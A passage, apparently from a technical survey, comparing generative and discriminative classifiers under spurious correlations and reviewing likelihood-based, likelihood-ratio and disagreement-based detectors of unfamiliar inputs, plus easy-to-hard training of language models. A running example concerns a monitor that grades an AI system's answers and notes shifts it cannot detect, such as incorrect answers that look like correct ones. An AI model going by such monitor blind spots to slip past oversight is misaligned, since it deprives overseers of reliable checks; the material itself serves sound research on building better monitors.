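Ding and colleagues also removed 90% of one class from the training set and left the test set unchanged, which creates label shift. GenNLI, which assumed that all labels were equally common, always beat InferSent, an older discriminative network, in these tests. On one two-class dataset, InferSent scored 47.3% when one class was reduced and 52.7% when the other was. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if InferSent always predicted the class that was not reduced. But RoBERTa beat GenNLI in all but one of the tests.

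The GenNLI paper's evidence on wrong labels is weaker. When half the labels in a two-class training set were flipped, GenNLI scored 58.8% and RoBERTa 52.0%. But flipping half the labels at random leaves almost no information about the correct ones, so GenNLI's advantage probably came from something else, possibly that its training settings were chosen using the same correctly labelled data on which its accuracy was reported. The paper also reports no consistent trend when the models were trained on one dataset and tested on another.

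Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, aimed at a known shortcut. The people who wrote the hypotheses tended to use words like "not" for contradictions, so a model can often guess the label without reading the premise. Their model scores the premise given the hypothesis and each label, then applies Bayes' rule:

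p(label | premise, hypothesis) ∝ p(premise | label, hypothesis) · p(label | hypothesis)

Only the last factor contains the shortcut. Setting that factor to the same value for every label prevents the hypothesis alone from favouring any of them.

The table shows accuracy in percent on two datasets. All the models start from the same pretrained language model. The "hard" test sets contain only examples on which the shortcut fails, which are not necessarily difficult for people.

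| Model | SNLI, standard | SNLI, hard | MNLI, standard | MNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 90.8 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Generative, label frequencies learned from the hypothesis | 84.4 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 60.8 |
| Generative, equal label frequencies | 70.8 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Generative, equal frequencies, after discriminative tuning | 86.3 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 76.5 |

With equal frequencies, the generative model's accuracy gap between the standard and hard test sets disappeared, but it was still 8 to 15 points less accurate than the discriminative model on the hard examples. A small gap can therefore just mean that a model does badly on both sets. Asael and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the generative model having to predict the whole premise, including the words that don't help explain the label. In a set of examples where people had highlighted the words that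 do, they highlighted less than 21% of the premise on average.

Discriminative tuning recovered most of the loss. The tuned model scored about one point higher than the discriminative model on hard SNLI examples and about two points lower on hard MNLI examples.

One variant targets a different shortcut, words shared by the two sentences. On the three parts of a test set where the sentences share nearly all their words, the generative model scored between 51% and 58%, and the discriminative model scored between 56% and 81%. Guessing gives 50%. Asael and colleagues suggest that the generative model did poorly because these inputs were too unlike its training data, where most pairs had one or two words in common.

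### CivilComments with a matched architecture

CivilComments consists of about 450,000 online comments that crowdworkers marked as toxic or not. The workers also recorded which groups of people each comment mentions, and these mentions are the spurious feature. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that two standard discriminative models, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on words for religion, race and sexual orientation in every training run.

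*WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes this dataset, defines 16 groups by combining eight identities with the two labels. One group, for example, contains the non-toxic comments that mention Muslims. The groups overlap, and comments that mention none of the identities belong to no group.

In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the generative classifier had the highest worst-group accuracy and by far the lowest accuracy overall.

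| Method | ID accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard discriminative training | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 87.9 | 49.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 89.2 | 55.6 |
| Class rebalancing | 90.1 | 58.1 |
| Generative | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The discriminative models in this table used a different architecture that reads text in both directions. To isolate the effect of the objective, Li and colleagues also trained one left-to-right architecture in all three set-ups, with the same number of parameters. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% for the discriminative version, 35.4% for the pseudo-generative version and 61.4% for the generative one. Learning to predict the text made almost no difference when the label came last, which counts against the idea that generative training helps by teaching the network better features in general.

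Worst-group accuracy can also vary widely between discriminative models. The left-to-right version scored 35.7% and the two-way version 53.3%, though their in-distribution accuracies were within a point of each other. The generative classifier's lead is 26 points over the left-to-right version and 8 points over the two-way version.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to what each model continues to learn during training. Once a discriminative model classifies most examples correctly with a shortcut, those examples have almost no loss left, so training on them no longer teaches the model the core feature. To test this, the team measured each example's gradient norm, which is how strongly it affects the update to the network's weights, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative model, the majority group's gradient norm soon vanished, while the minority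 group's started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradient norms, which rose slightly over training.

This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. As Li and colleagues note, a generative model can always make a given text a little more probable, so its gradient never reaches zero. Most of that gradient may concern grammar and vocabulary unrelated to toxicity. The pseudo-generative model also learns to predict every word, so its total gradient should persist too, yet it did no better than the discriminative model. A better test would measure only the part of the gradient that changes the difference between the two labels' scores.

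### Sentiment in two styles

On synthetic data, Kasa and colleagues found that their generative network relied more on a spurious feature than a discriminative one did. To test whether the same is true for text, they created a shortcut in SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They used a language model to rewrite each sentence in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean style, keeping its sentiment. In the most extreme training set, slang went with positive sentences and Shakespearean style with negative ones in 90% of cases. At test time, they assigned the styles at random.

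One study compared BERT, a discriminative model that reads text in both directions, with GPT-2, a left-to-right language model used as a generative classifier. GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy at every strength of the correlation. When the correlation was 90%, GPT-2's worst-group accuracy fell to nearly zero, compared with about 27% for BERT.

Kasa and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, presumably on test data that keep the training correlation. If the two labels are about equally common, the figure can't come from the test with random styles, because each of the four groups would hold a quarter of the sentences and a model that gets one group entirely wrong can't exceed 75%.

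Style may be an especially damaging shortcut for a generative classifier because it affects nearly every word. If style matches the label 90% of the time, it should multiply the odds by 9 in total, regardless of sentence length. A good model learns this because, after a few Shakespearean words, it assigns a higher probability to seeing more of them under either label. A weaker model may count each "doth" and "'tis" as new evidence for "negative", as naive Bayes does with duplicate features. Checking whether the error grows with sentence length could test this conjecture.

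BERT and GPT-2 also differ in architecture, size and pretraining, and Kasa and colleagues say that this experiment can't establish the cause by itself. It may not rule out a simple weakness with one style either, although they argue that it does. They reason that a model that reads Shakespearean English badly would do equally badly on positive and negative sentences in that style. But a model that can't detect sentiment in Shakespearean sentences might call them all negative, since most were negative in training. It would then get the negative ones right and the positive ones wrong, as happened in the experiment.

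### CivilComments again, with the opposite result

Kasa and colleagues then trained four kinds of model on CivilComments. They trained the small, medium and large versions from scratch. Each cell gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Model | Small (3.3M parameters) | Medium (30.3M) | Large (120.4M) | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
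| GPT-2, generative | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| Hidden-word model, pseudo-generative | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

The generative model trails BERT at every size. The zero in the "small" column is not evidence about shortcuts, though, because neither that model nor the small hidden-word model appears to have learned the task at all. The two have exactly the same scores, which match those of a classifier that calls every comment non-toxic. If 88.6% of the comments are non-toxic, such a classifier has an accuracy of 88.6%, gets every toxic group entirely wrong, and has a weighted F1 score (an accuracy measure averaged over the classes in proportion to their size) of 0.833, which is what Kasa and colleagues report.

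The medium and large models are better evidence. The pseudo-generative GPT-2 had the highest worst-group accuracy at both sizes, with 52.9% for medium and 54.0% for large. But after pretraining, its accuracy fell to 40.6%, below BERT's.

BERT and GPT-2 are different networks, but the two GPT-2 rows differ only in the position of the label and the way the model classifies. They can therefore be compared with the matched test by Li and colleagues:

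| Models trained from scratch | Label last, with loss on all tokens | Label first |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 42M parameters | 91.7 / 35.4 | 79.8 / 61.4 |
| Kasa and colleagues, 30.3M | 91.6 / 52.9 | 89.7 / 27.1 |
| Kasa and colleagues, 120.4M | 92.1 / 54.0 | 90.0 / 36.7 |

Moving the label to the front raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points in one team's experiments and lowered it by 17 to 26 points in the other's. Differences between BERT and GPT-2 can't explain this, because each row compares the same architecture with and without the label at the front. Pretraining can't either, because all of these models were trained from scratch.

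### Class frequencies as a possible explanation

A generative classifier that leaves out p(y) treats toxic and non-toxic comments as equally common, so it flags many more comments than one that uses the actual toxic rate of 11.4%. Leaving out p(y) can therefore change worst-group accuracy even when the learned p(x|y) is the same.

The monitor's two bell curves illustrate the size of the effect if the one centred on +1 describes toxic comments and the one centred on −1 describes non-toxic comments. If the classifier uses equal class frequencies, its boundary is at zero and it gets 84.1% of each class right. If it uses the true frequencies, the boundary moves to about 1.03 and overall accuracy rises to 92.3%, but accuracy on toxic comments falls to 49.0%. Switching from the true frequencies to equal ones would therefore lower overall accuracy by 8 points and raise accuracy on toxic comments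 by 35 points. In the matched test by Li and colleagues, the generative classifier was 12 points worse overall than the discriminative one and 26 points better on the worst group.

Other studies make this explanation more plausible. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) attributes most of the imbalance across the 16 groups to the scarcity of toxic comments, and finds class balancing particularly effective on CivilComments for that reason. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) finds that balancing the classes can be a major factor in worst-group accuracy. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that simply balancing classes or groups performed as well as the specialised methods of the time.

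Li and colleagues also trained a discriminative model on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. It scored 3.3 points lower on the worst group than the generative classifier, which is the main evidence against the idea that equal class frequencies explain the generative classifier's advantage. But rebalancing lowered the discriminative model's overall accuracy by only half a point compared with standard training, so it may have moved that model's decision boundary much less than equal frequencies moved the generative classifier's.

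Neither paper makes clear which class frequencies the software used. Li and colleagues' printed algorithm includes p(y), but they describe the text classifier as comparing only the loss on the text. Their overall accuracy of 79.8% is well below what a classifier would get by never flagging anything, which suggests that they used equal frequencies. Kasa and colleagues state that they assume equal frequencies, but the sum in their formula starts with the label token. If their software scores that token, the score includes the class frequencies. Their generative models' accuracies of 88% to 90% look more like the result of using the true frequencies.

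If the two teams did differ in this way, much of the reversal would disappear. There would also be weaker evidence that the generative classifier avoided a shortcut on this dataset, because part of its gain would come from flagging more comments of every kind. This remains a conjecture until someone checks the code or the stored scores.

### Other differences between the two studies

Several further differences are on record:

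| | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure for choosing the final model | Accuracy averaged equally over the classes | Weighted F1 |
| Settings for the generative model | Tuned several, by how well the model predicted the text | One learning rate for all language models |
| Identities that define the groups | Follow the *WILDS* benchmark | Include "jewish" and "homosexual gay or lesbian" |
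| Repeated runs on CivilComments | No spread reported in the results table | One random seed |

The measures used to choose models favour different behaviour. A classifier that never flags a comment scores 50% on class-averaged accuracy but 0.833 on weighted F1, so choosing by weighted F1 does little to reject models that miss most toxic comments.

The learning rate may have hurt the generative models more than the discriminative ones. Kasa and colleagues used 0.00002, which is typical for adjusting a pretrained model but low for training from scratch. Predicting whole comments takes more learning than predicting one label, so a slow or short training run could leave a generative model further from its best performance. Early stopping may have had a similar effect in their synthetic data experiments. However, a low learning rate is less of a handicap for a pretrained model, and their pretrained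 generative model also trailed BERT, by 12 points.

The groups don't match exactly either. *UNMASK* lists "other religions" and "LGBTQ" among the standard identities, where Kasa and colleagues list narrower categories. Narrower groups contain fewer comments, so the lowest group score tends to be lower and to vary more by chance. This limits comparisons between the two papers, but within each paper all models were tested on the same groups.

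None of these differences clearly explains the gap in results when the label comes last. For models of similar size, Li and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 35.4% and Kasa and colleagues report 52.9%. Class frequencies can't be the reason, because both models learn p(y|x) directly from data with the same mix of labels. Li and colleagues chose models by class-averaged accuracy, which should have raised their figure, yet theirs is lower. Some unidentified detail of training or evaluation therefore changes worst-group accuracy by 17.5 points, about two thirds of the largest effect that either team attributes to label position.

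Either team could settle part of the dispute without training a new model. Because 11.4% of comments are toxic, switching between equal and true class frequencies shifts each comment's log-odds by 2.05. The team could apply that shift to its stored scores, or lower the discriminative model's threshold until it flags as many comments as the generative model, and then recompute worst-group accuracy.

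## Density models as detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The experiments so far tested whether generative classifiers give better labels under shift. A model of the inputs might also help identify inputs that a classifier should not label. Where p(x) is low, a classifier has seen few or no training examples, so its predictions there may be little better than guesses. Its users could fit a density model to the training inputs and refer any input with a low p(x) to a person. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop as an early version of this idea.

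### A threshold on likelihood

The likelihood of an input is the value of p(x) that the density model gives it. A simple detector uses a likelihood cut-off that 95% of familiar inputs exceed, and flags every input below it as unfamiliar.

If the company with the monitor fits a density model to its whole pool of answers, easy and hard, the detector flags the 5% of answers with scores above about 2.65 or below about −2.65. These are the easiest answers for the monitor, which labels 99.7% of them correctly. The hardest answers, with scores near 0, have the highest density in the pool, so a likelihood threshold would flag them last.

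Suppose the company instead fits the density model only to the easy training answers, those with scores above 1.47 or below −1.47. The detector then flags every hard answer, about two thirds of the pool. These answers are unfamiliar, but the company needs the monitor for them because its staff can't judge them.

So it matters whether an input is unusual, whether it is hard (meaning the score leaves its label uncertain), and whether the prediction is wrong. The table gives three examples, in which "unusual" means unusual compared with the whole pool.

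| Answer | Unusual? | Hard? | Prediction wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 6, correct | Yes | No | No |
| Score of 0.1, correct | No | Yes | No |
| Score of 1.8, incorrect | No | No | Yes |

A density model can flag the first answer. The monitor's own probability of about 55% shows that the second is hard. Nothing flags the third, because 1.8 is a common score and about 97% of answers with that score are correct.

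### Higher likelihood for foreign images

Nalisnick and colleagues found that likelihood can fail even as a way to detect unusual inputs. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. A normalizing flow is a network that turns images into simple noise by reversible steps, which makes it possible to calculate p(x) exactly.

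Likelihood here is in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The average was 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for the house numbers. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the model gave a typical house-number image a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A model trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits (MNIST) than to clothing.

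The problem also occurred with a model that predicts images pixel by pixel and with a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs them. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

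Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the pixel values. The two collections have roughly the same average image, but the house-number images vary less around it. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood further. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of any tested, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

### Why the densest point is almost never sampled

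A high-dimensional Gaussian shows how this can happen. Take one with d = 3,072 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At distance r from the mean, its log-density is

log p(x) = −r²/2 − (d/2) log 2π

The density is highest at the mean, where r = 0. But for a random sample, r² is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so r is close to √3072, or 55.4. Nearly all samples have an r between 53 and 58. The density at the mean is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at a typical sample, but the chance that a sample falls within a distance of 50 from the mean is less than one in a trillion, because the volume within distance r grows in proportion to r³⁰⁷² and so there is far more space further out.

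Suppose that unfamiliar inputs come from a Gaussian with the same mean but half the standard deviation. Their typical distance from the mean is 27.7, and their log-density under the original model is about 1,152 higher than that of familiar inputs. A detector that flags low likelihoods would miss essentially all of them.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is particularly common when the foreign data are "simpler" than the training data. A standard identity helps to explain this. If the foreign inputs follow a distribution q, then

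average log p(x) = −entropy of q − KL(q‖p)

Entropy measures how varied the foreign inputs are, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures how badly the model fits them. The inputs' average log-likelihood rises when either quantity falls. In the Gaussian example, halving the standard deviation adds 0.69 per dimension to the average log-likelihood through lower entropy and subtracts only 0.32 through the worse fit.

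A natural fix is to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) propose such a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. The test compares the average log-likelihood of a batch of new inputs with the average on the training data, and flags the batch if the two differ too much in either direction. They set the threshold by measuring how much the average varies across many random batches of held-out familiar data.

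The test succeeded in several of the cases where a simple threshold had failed, but the results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of density model. It can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because very different inputs can have the same likelihood. In the Gaussian example, an input with one value of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros is as far from the center as a familiar input is expected to be, although no random sample would look like it.

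### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to remove the background's contribution to the likelihood, which has little to do with whether an input is familiar. They treat an input as background, such as the black area around a handwritten digit, plus meaningful content. If the two are independent, the log-likelihood is the sum of a background term and a content term, and the background term can dominate.

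They therefore train two density models. One learns from the normal training inputs, and the other from copies in which a random 10% to 20% or so of the values have been replaced by others. The replacements destroy much of the meaningful structure but leave general statistics mostly intact. The detector's score is

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If both models capture the background equally well, it cancels out. A low score then means the input lacks the structure specific to the training data.

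Ren and colleagues developed the method for identifying bacteria from DNA. Their training data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the foreign test data came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood alone depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, which many unrelated bacteria share. In the image tests, likelihood similarly depended on the proportion of black pixels.

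The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random foreign input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower figure means the detector usually ranks the familiar input as more unusual.

| Training data | Foreign data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 |
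| Known bacteria | Newly discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The ratio also did better than every classifier-based detector in the clothing and bacteria tests. The highest scores among those detectors were 0.942 on clothing and 0.697 on bacteria. But the improvement on bacterial DNA is modest. With the threshold set for a true positive rate of 80%, the false positive rate was still 47%.

Ren and colleagues chose the settings of the background model using other foreign data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. They also found that foreign bacteria were easier to detect the more they differed genetically from the training classes. A monitor, however, may have to detect hard answers that look much like easy ones from the same subject.

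### What a perfect density model leaves open

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model may fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, because density depends on how one chooses to represent the inputs.

Suppose an AI system's response times are spread evenly between 1 and 100 seconds. Every time has the same density, so none is more unusual than another. Staff could instead record the logarithm or the square of the time without losing any information. If they record the logarithm, the density at 100 seconds is 100 times that at 1 second, and a threshold that flags low densities will flag the fastest responses. If they record the square, it will flag the slowest.

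For an invertible change of representation z = f(x), the general rule is

p(z) = p(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|

The denominator measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching a region lowers its density, and compressing it raises it. Le Lan and Dinh prove that f can be chosen to rank inputs by density in almost any order. With two or more dimensions, f can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they also rely on density.

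In their example, nearly all pixels are various shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the white pixels fall in a range of colours one thousandth the size of the black range, so their density is the same as that of the black pixels. A threshold on the density, even if the density is exact, would flag only the dark grey pixels.

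Text has probabilities rather than densities, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly. But Le Lan and Dinh point out a similar problem with text, because its probabilities depend on choices such as how to divide it into tokens. Also, if a common idea has thousands of equally good wordings, each will have a low probability.

Likelihood ratios don't depend on the representation, because the stretching factor is the same in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. But someone still has to choose the denominator, and Le Lan and Dinh describe this as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. A simple density threshold also relies on a guess that anomalies are spread evenly over whatever representation the data happen to have.

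The same cancellation occurs when a generative classifier compares p(x|y) across classes. A change of representation affects p(x|y) equally for every class, at least if the models are perfect, and so does background that fits every class equally well. The failures of p(x) as a detector are therefore not evidence that generative classifiers choose the wrong labels.

### Detecting noise and blur

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, tested density models on a subtler problem, in which a photograph's quality changes but its subject doesn't. They call this covariate shift, though their definition concerns fine image detail and doesn't mention p(y|x). They trained models on clean images and tested them on copies with noise, blur, altered contrast and other defects. They used 95 corrupted test sets for CIFAR-10 and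 75 for ImageNet200, a 200-class version of ImageNet.

Likelihood detected noise well but gave blurred images high scores, as one would expect if simpler images receive higher likelihoods. A second measure, the size of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the image, detected blurred images well but noise poorly. Viviers and colleagues combined the two by measuring how many standard deviations each lies from its average on the training data, in either direction, and adding the distances.

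They also built CovariateFlow, which separates an image into a blurred version and the remaining fine detail, then models the detail given the blurred version. The table gives AUROC averaged over all corruptions.

| Model and score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 0.577 | 0.362 |
| Glow, gradient size | 0.416 | 0.510 |
| Glow, combined score | 0.693 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion model, reconstruction error | 0.675 | 0.629 |
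| CovariateFlow, combined score | 0.749 | 0.723 |

The combined score clearly helps, but even the best detector would be inconvenient in practice, because its false positive rate was about 60% on both datasets at a true positive rate of 95%. Its AUROC rose with the severity of the corruption, from 0.659 to 0.817 on CIFAR-10. These tests measure whether a method can recognise a defect, but a classifier may still label a slightly blurred photograph correctly.

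### Uncertainty and robustness of single predictions

A generative classifier can also help assess its own predictions. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) compares two ways to do this. Uncertainty measures estimate how likely a prediction is to be wrong, for example from the probability of the chosen class. Robustness measures calculate how much the learned distribution could change before the prediction changes.

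For their global measure, they replace a fraction ε of the joint distribution p(x, y) with an arbitrary other distribution. In the worst case, the replacement puts all its probability on the same input with the second-best label. The prediction can then change once ε reaches Δ / (1 + Δ), where

Δ = p(x) × [p(best label|x) − p(second-best label|x)]

Robustness is low if the input is unusual or the leading labels are nearly tied. A purely discriminative classifier can't be used to compute this number, because it doesn't model p(x). The local measure applies the same kind of change to each of the model's individual distributions, such as the frequency of one feature in one class, and finds the smallest one that could alter the prediction.

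Detavernier and De Bock compared the two robustness measures with six uncertainty measures on 14 small public datasets. They used two generative classifiers, naive Bayes and Generative Forests, which are related to random forests. For each measure, they discarded predictions in order from least to most reliable by that measure, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining predictions over every possible number discarded.

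With the normal training data, the local measure came first on 6 of the 14 datasets for naive Bayes and 7 for Generative Forests. When the training set was cut to 50 examples and each feature value had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random other value, the local measure came first on 9 of the 14 datasets for naive Bayes. Its lead was often small. On a bank marketing dataset, for example, it scored 0.920, against 0.914 for the best uncertainty measure.

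Global robustness did badly on its own, perhaps partly because p(x) varies so much between inputs. But for naive Bayes on the normal training data, ranking predictions by a weighted combination of global robustness and an uncertainty measure did better than using either alone on 8 of the 14 datasets.

This evidence supports using a generative classifier's joint distribution to decide which predictions to trust. The study did not include discriminative classifiers, so it doesn't show that generative ones are better at this. The shift was also artificial, and adding noise to the training features changes p(y|x) as well as p(x).

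### Disagreement between classifiers

Another approach avoids modelling p(x) altogether. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, look for shifts that may make a classifier less accurate and try to ignore the rest. Their method, Detectron, tests whether other classifiers could fit the training data equally well but give different answers on the new inputs. If so, the training data do not determine the right answers there. The test has four steps:

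1. Collect a small batch of new inputs without labels.
2. Train another classifier on the original training data, with a small reward for contradicting the deployed classifier on the batch. Contradicting it on the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training example right.
3. Set aside the inputs on which it succeeded and repeat with the rest, using up to five classifiers in total. Record the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagreed.
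4. Do the same with many batches of held-out familiar inputs. Raise an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of these.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a later method that replaces the repeated training with sampling. The last layer of its classifier is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible outputs instead of just one. D3M draws many samples from this range and records the largest share of a batch on which any one sample contradicts the average prediction. It needs no training data once the classifier is in use.

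The next table shows how often each method detected a real shift, with false alarms limited to 5%. In Camelyon17, the tissue images come from a new hospital. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set collected in a subtly different way from CIFAR-10. The heart disease data come from different health systems.

| Method | Camelyon17, 10 inputs | CIFAR-10.1, 50 inputs | Heart disease, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
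| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 16% | 4% | 66% |
| Classifier trained to tell new inputs from old | 11% | 4% | 98% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy of predictions | 14% | 68% | 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 97% | 83% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy of predictions | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| D3M | 89% | 74% | 69% |

The relative Mahalanobis distance is the closest of these to a density model, since it measures how far an input lies from Gaussians fitted to a network's internal features. On the new images in CIFAR-10.1, it raised an alarm no more often than it would have by chance, even though the classifier was less accurate on them.

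Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse in hospital records, using a classifier that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. The patients' data changed over several years, but the classifier's performance hardly fell. Distance-based detectors still raised many alarms, while D3M did not raise the alarm. In another test, they trained the classifier on patients aged 18 to 52, then gradually added patients over 85. Performance fell, and D3M detected the change more often as the share of older patients grew.

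D3M takes less compute to run than Detectron, but Nguyen and colleagues report that its detection rate varies more between runs and that it needs more careful tuning. Its statistical guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift.

Disagreement between classifiers could reveal that a monitor trained on easy answers relies on a shortcut. Suppose an answer's score and its length each predict the right label on every easy answer. One classifier can then use the score and another the length, and they will disagree on hard answers where the two conflict. A density model would not flag those answers as unfamiliar if they were common in the data used to fit it.

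But disagreement doesn't prove that the deployed monitor's boundary is a bad one. If the score is the monitor's only feature, any boundary between −1.47 and 1.47 fits the easy answers equally well, so Detectron could find classifiers that disagree with the monitor on nearly every hard answer. A boundary at 0 would still be the best possible rule.

Classifiers can also agree and all be wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues note that covariate shift is the only kind of shift one can identify without labels. If an AI system starts to produce incorrect answers with the same scores and lengths as correct ones, p(y|x) has changed but the monitor's inputs look the same, so neither a density model nor a disagreement test that uses those inputs can detect the change.

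These experiments used images and tables rather than language model answers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, D3M can also work with text classifiers built on features from a language model such as BERT. It does not yet work with a language model that classifies by following a prompt, which lacks the Bayesian last layer that D3M samples from.

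## Training language models on easy examples and testing them on hard ones

A detector can flag hard answers as unfamiliar, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would label them correctly. To measure that, researchers need hard questions whose answers they already know. They leave the labels for these questions out of training and use them only to grade the monitor.

### The share of the gap recovered

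In the usual design, researchers rank questions by difficulty, train a language model on the easy ones and test it on the hard ones. They compare it with a model trained on hard labels, and with the original model, which gets no labelled examples. Hase and colleagues combine the three models' accuracies on hard test questions into one number, the Supervision Gap Recovered:

(easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

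Suppose the untrained model gets 40% of the hard questions right, the easy-trained model 54% and the hard-trained model 56%. Easy training then recovers 14 of the 16 points gained by hard training, or about 88% of the gap. A value of 0% means the easy labels were useless, and 100% means they were as good as hard ones. A model can have a high value and still be inaccurate. The easy-trained model in this example gets 46% of the hard questions wrong.

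The share of the gap recovered is a noisy measure when the gap is small. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, ten labelled examples raised the accuracy of Llama-2-70B from 48.3% to 56.8%. That gap is 8.5 points, so a 2-point error in the easy-trained model's accuracy changes the share recovered by 23 percentage points. Hase and colleagues had 603 college-level MMLU questions, so each accuracy estimate had a standard error of about 2 points.

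### The optimistic result

Hase and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using the seven measures of difficulty described earlier. They trained the models in three ways. In-context learning puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The other two methods used 160 examples, either to fit a linear head, which is a probe, or to train a small set of added weights with QLoRA.

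The table gives their results, with 95% confidence intervals, for Llama-2-70B using in-context learning. ARC contains American school science questions, StrategyQA contains yes/no trivia questions that require several facts, and GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems.

| Dataset | Measure of difficulty | Gap recovered | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% ± 10 | 1,588 |
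| ARC | Expert rating | 98% ± 36 | 1,588 |
| ARC | Type of thinking | 100% ± 20 | 1,588 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 97% ± 59 | 603 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% ± 93 | 427 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% ± 60 | 333 |

The paper concludes that easy training usually recovers 70% to 100% of the gap. The evidence is strong on ARC but much weaker elsewhere, and on StrategyQA the interval includes zero.

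They also tested a larger jump in difficulty, from third- or eighth-grade training questions to college test questions. The share recovered was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. The school questions came from ARC and the college questions from MMLU, so the change of dataset may explain some of the loss relative to high-school examples.

Easy labels can even be better training data for hard questions than hard labels are, if they are cheaper or more reliable. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the budget on easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. On MMLU, easy labels also did better when 10% of them were wrong, compared with 20% of the hard labels.

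Their explanation is that the model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and a few easy examples are enough to make it use that knowledge. To test whether the examples instead merely teach the answer format, they wrote prompts with trivial questions in the same format as MMLU and StrategyQA. Accuracy still depended on which examples were in the prompt, so learning the format doesn't fully explain the results.

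They don't report this check for GSM8K, where format probably matters more. On a random mix of GSM8K questions, Llama-2-70B scored 4.8% without examples and 56.2% with eight. An increase that large suggests that, without examples, the model had trouble with something other than the arithmetic, such as giving its answer in the expected form. Easy examples could fix that just as well as hard ones.

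### Difficulty estimated from models' answers

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came to a more pessimistic conclusion. They ranked questions by how language models perform on them, using item response theory, a method that testing organisations use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students together. Their version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

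1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

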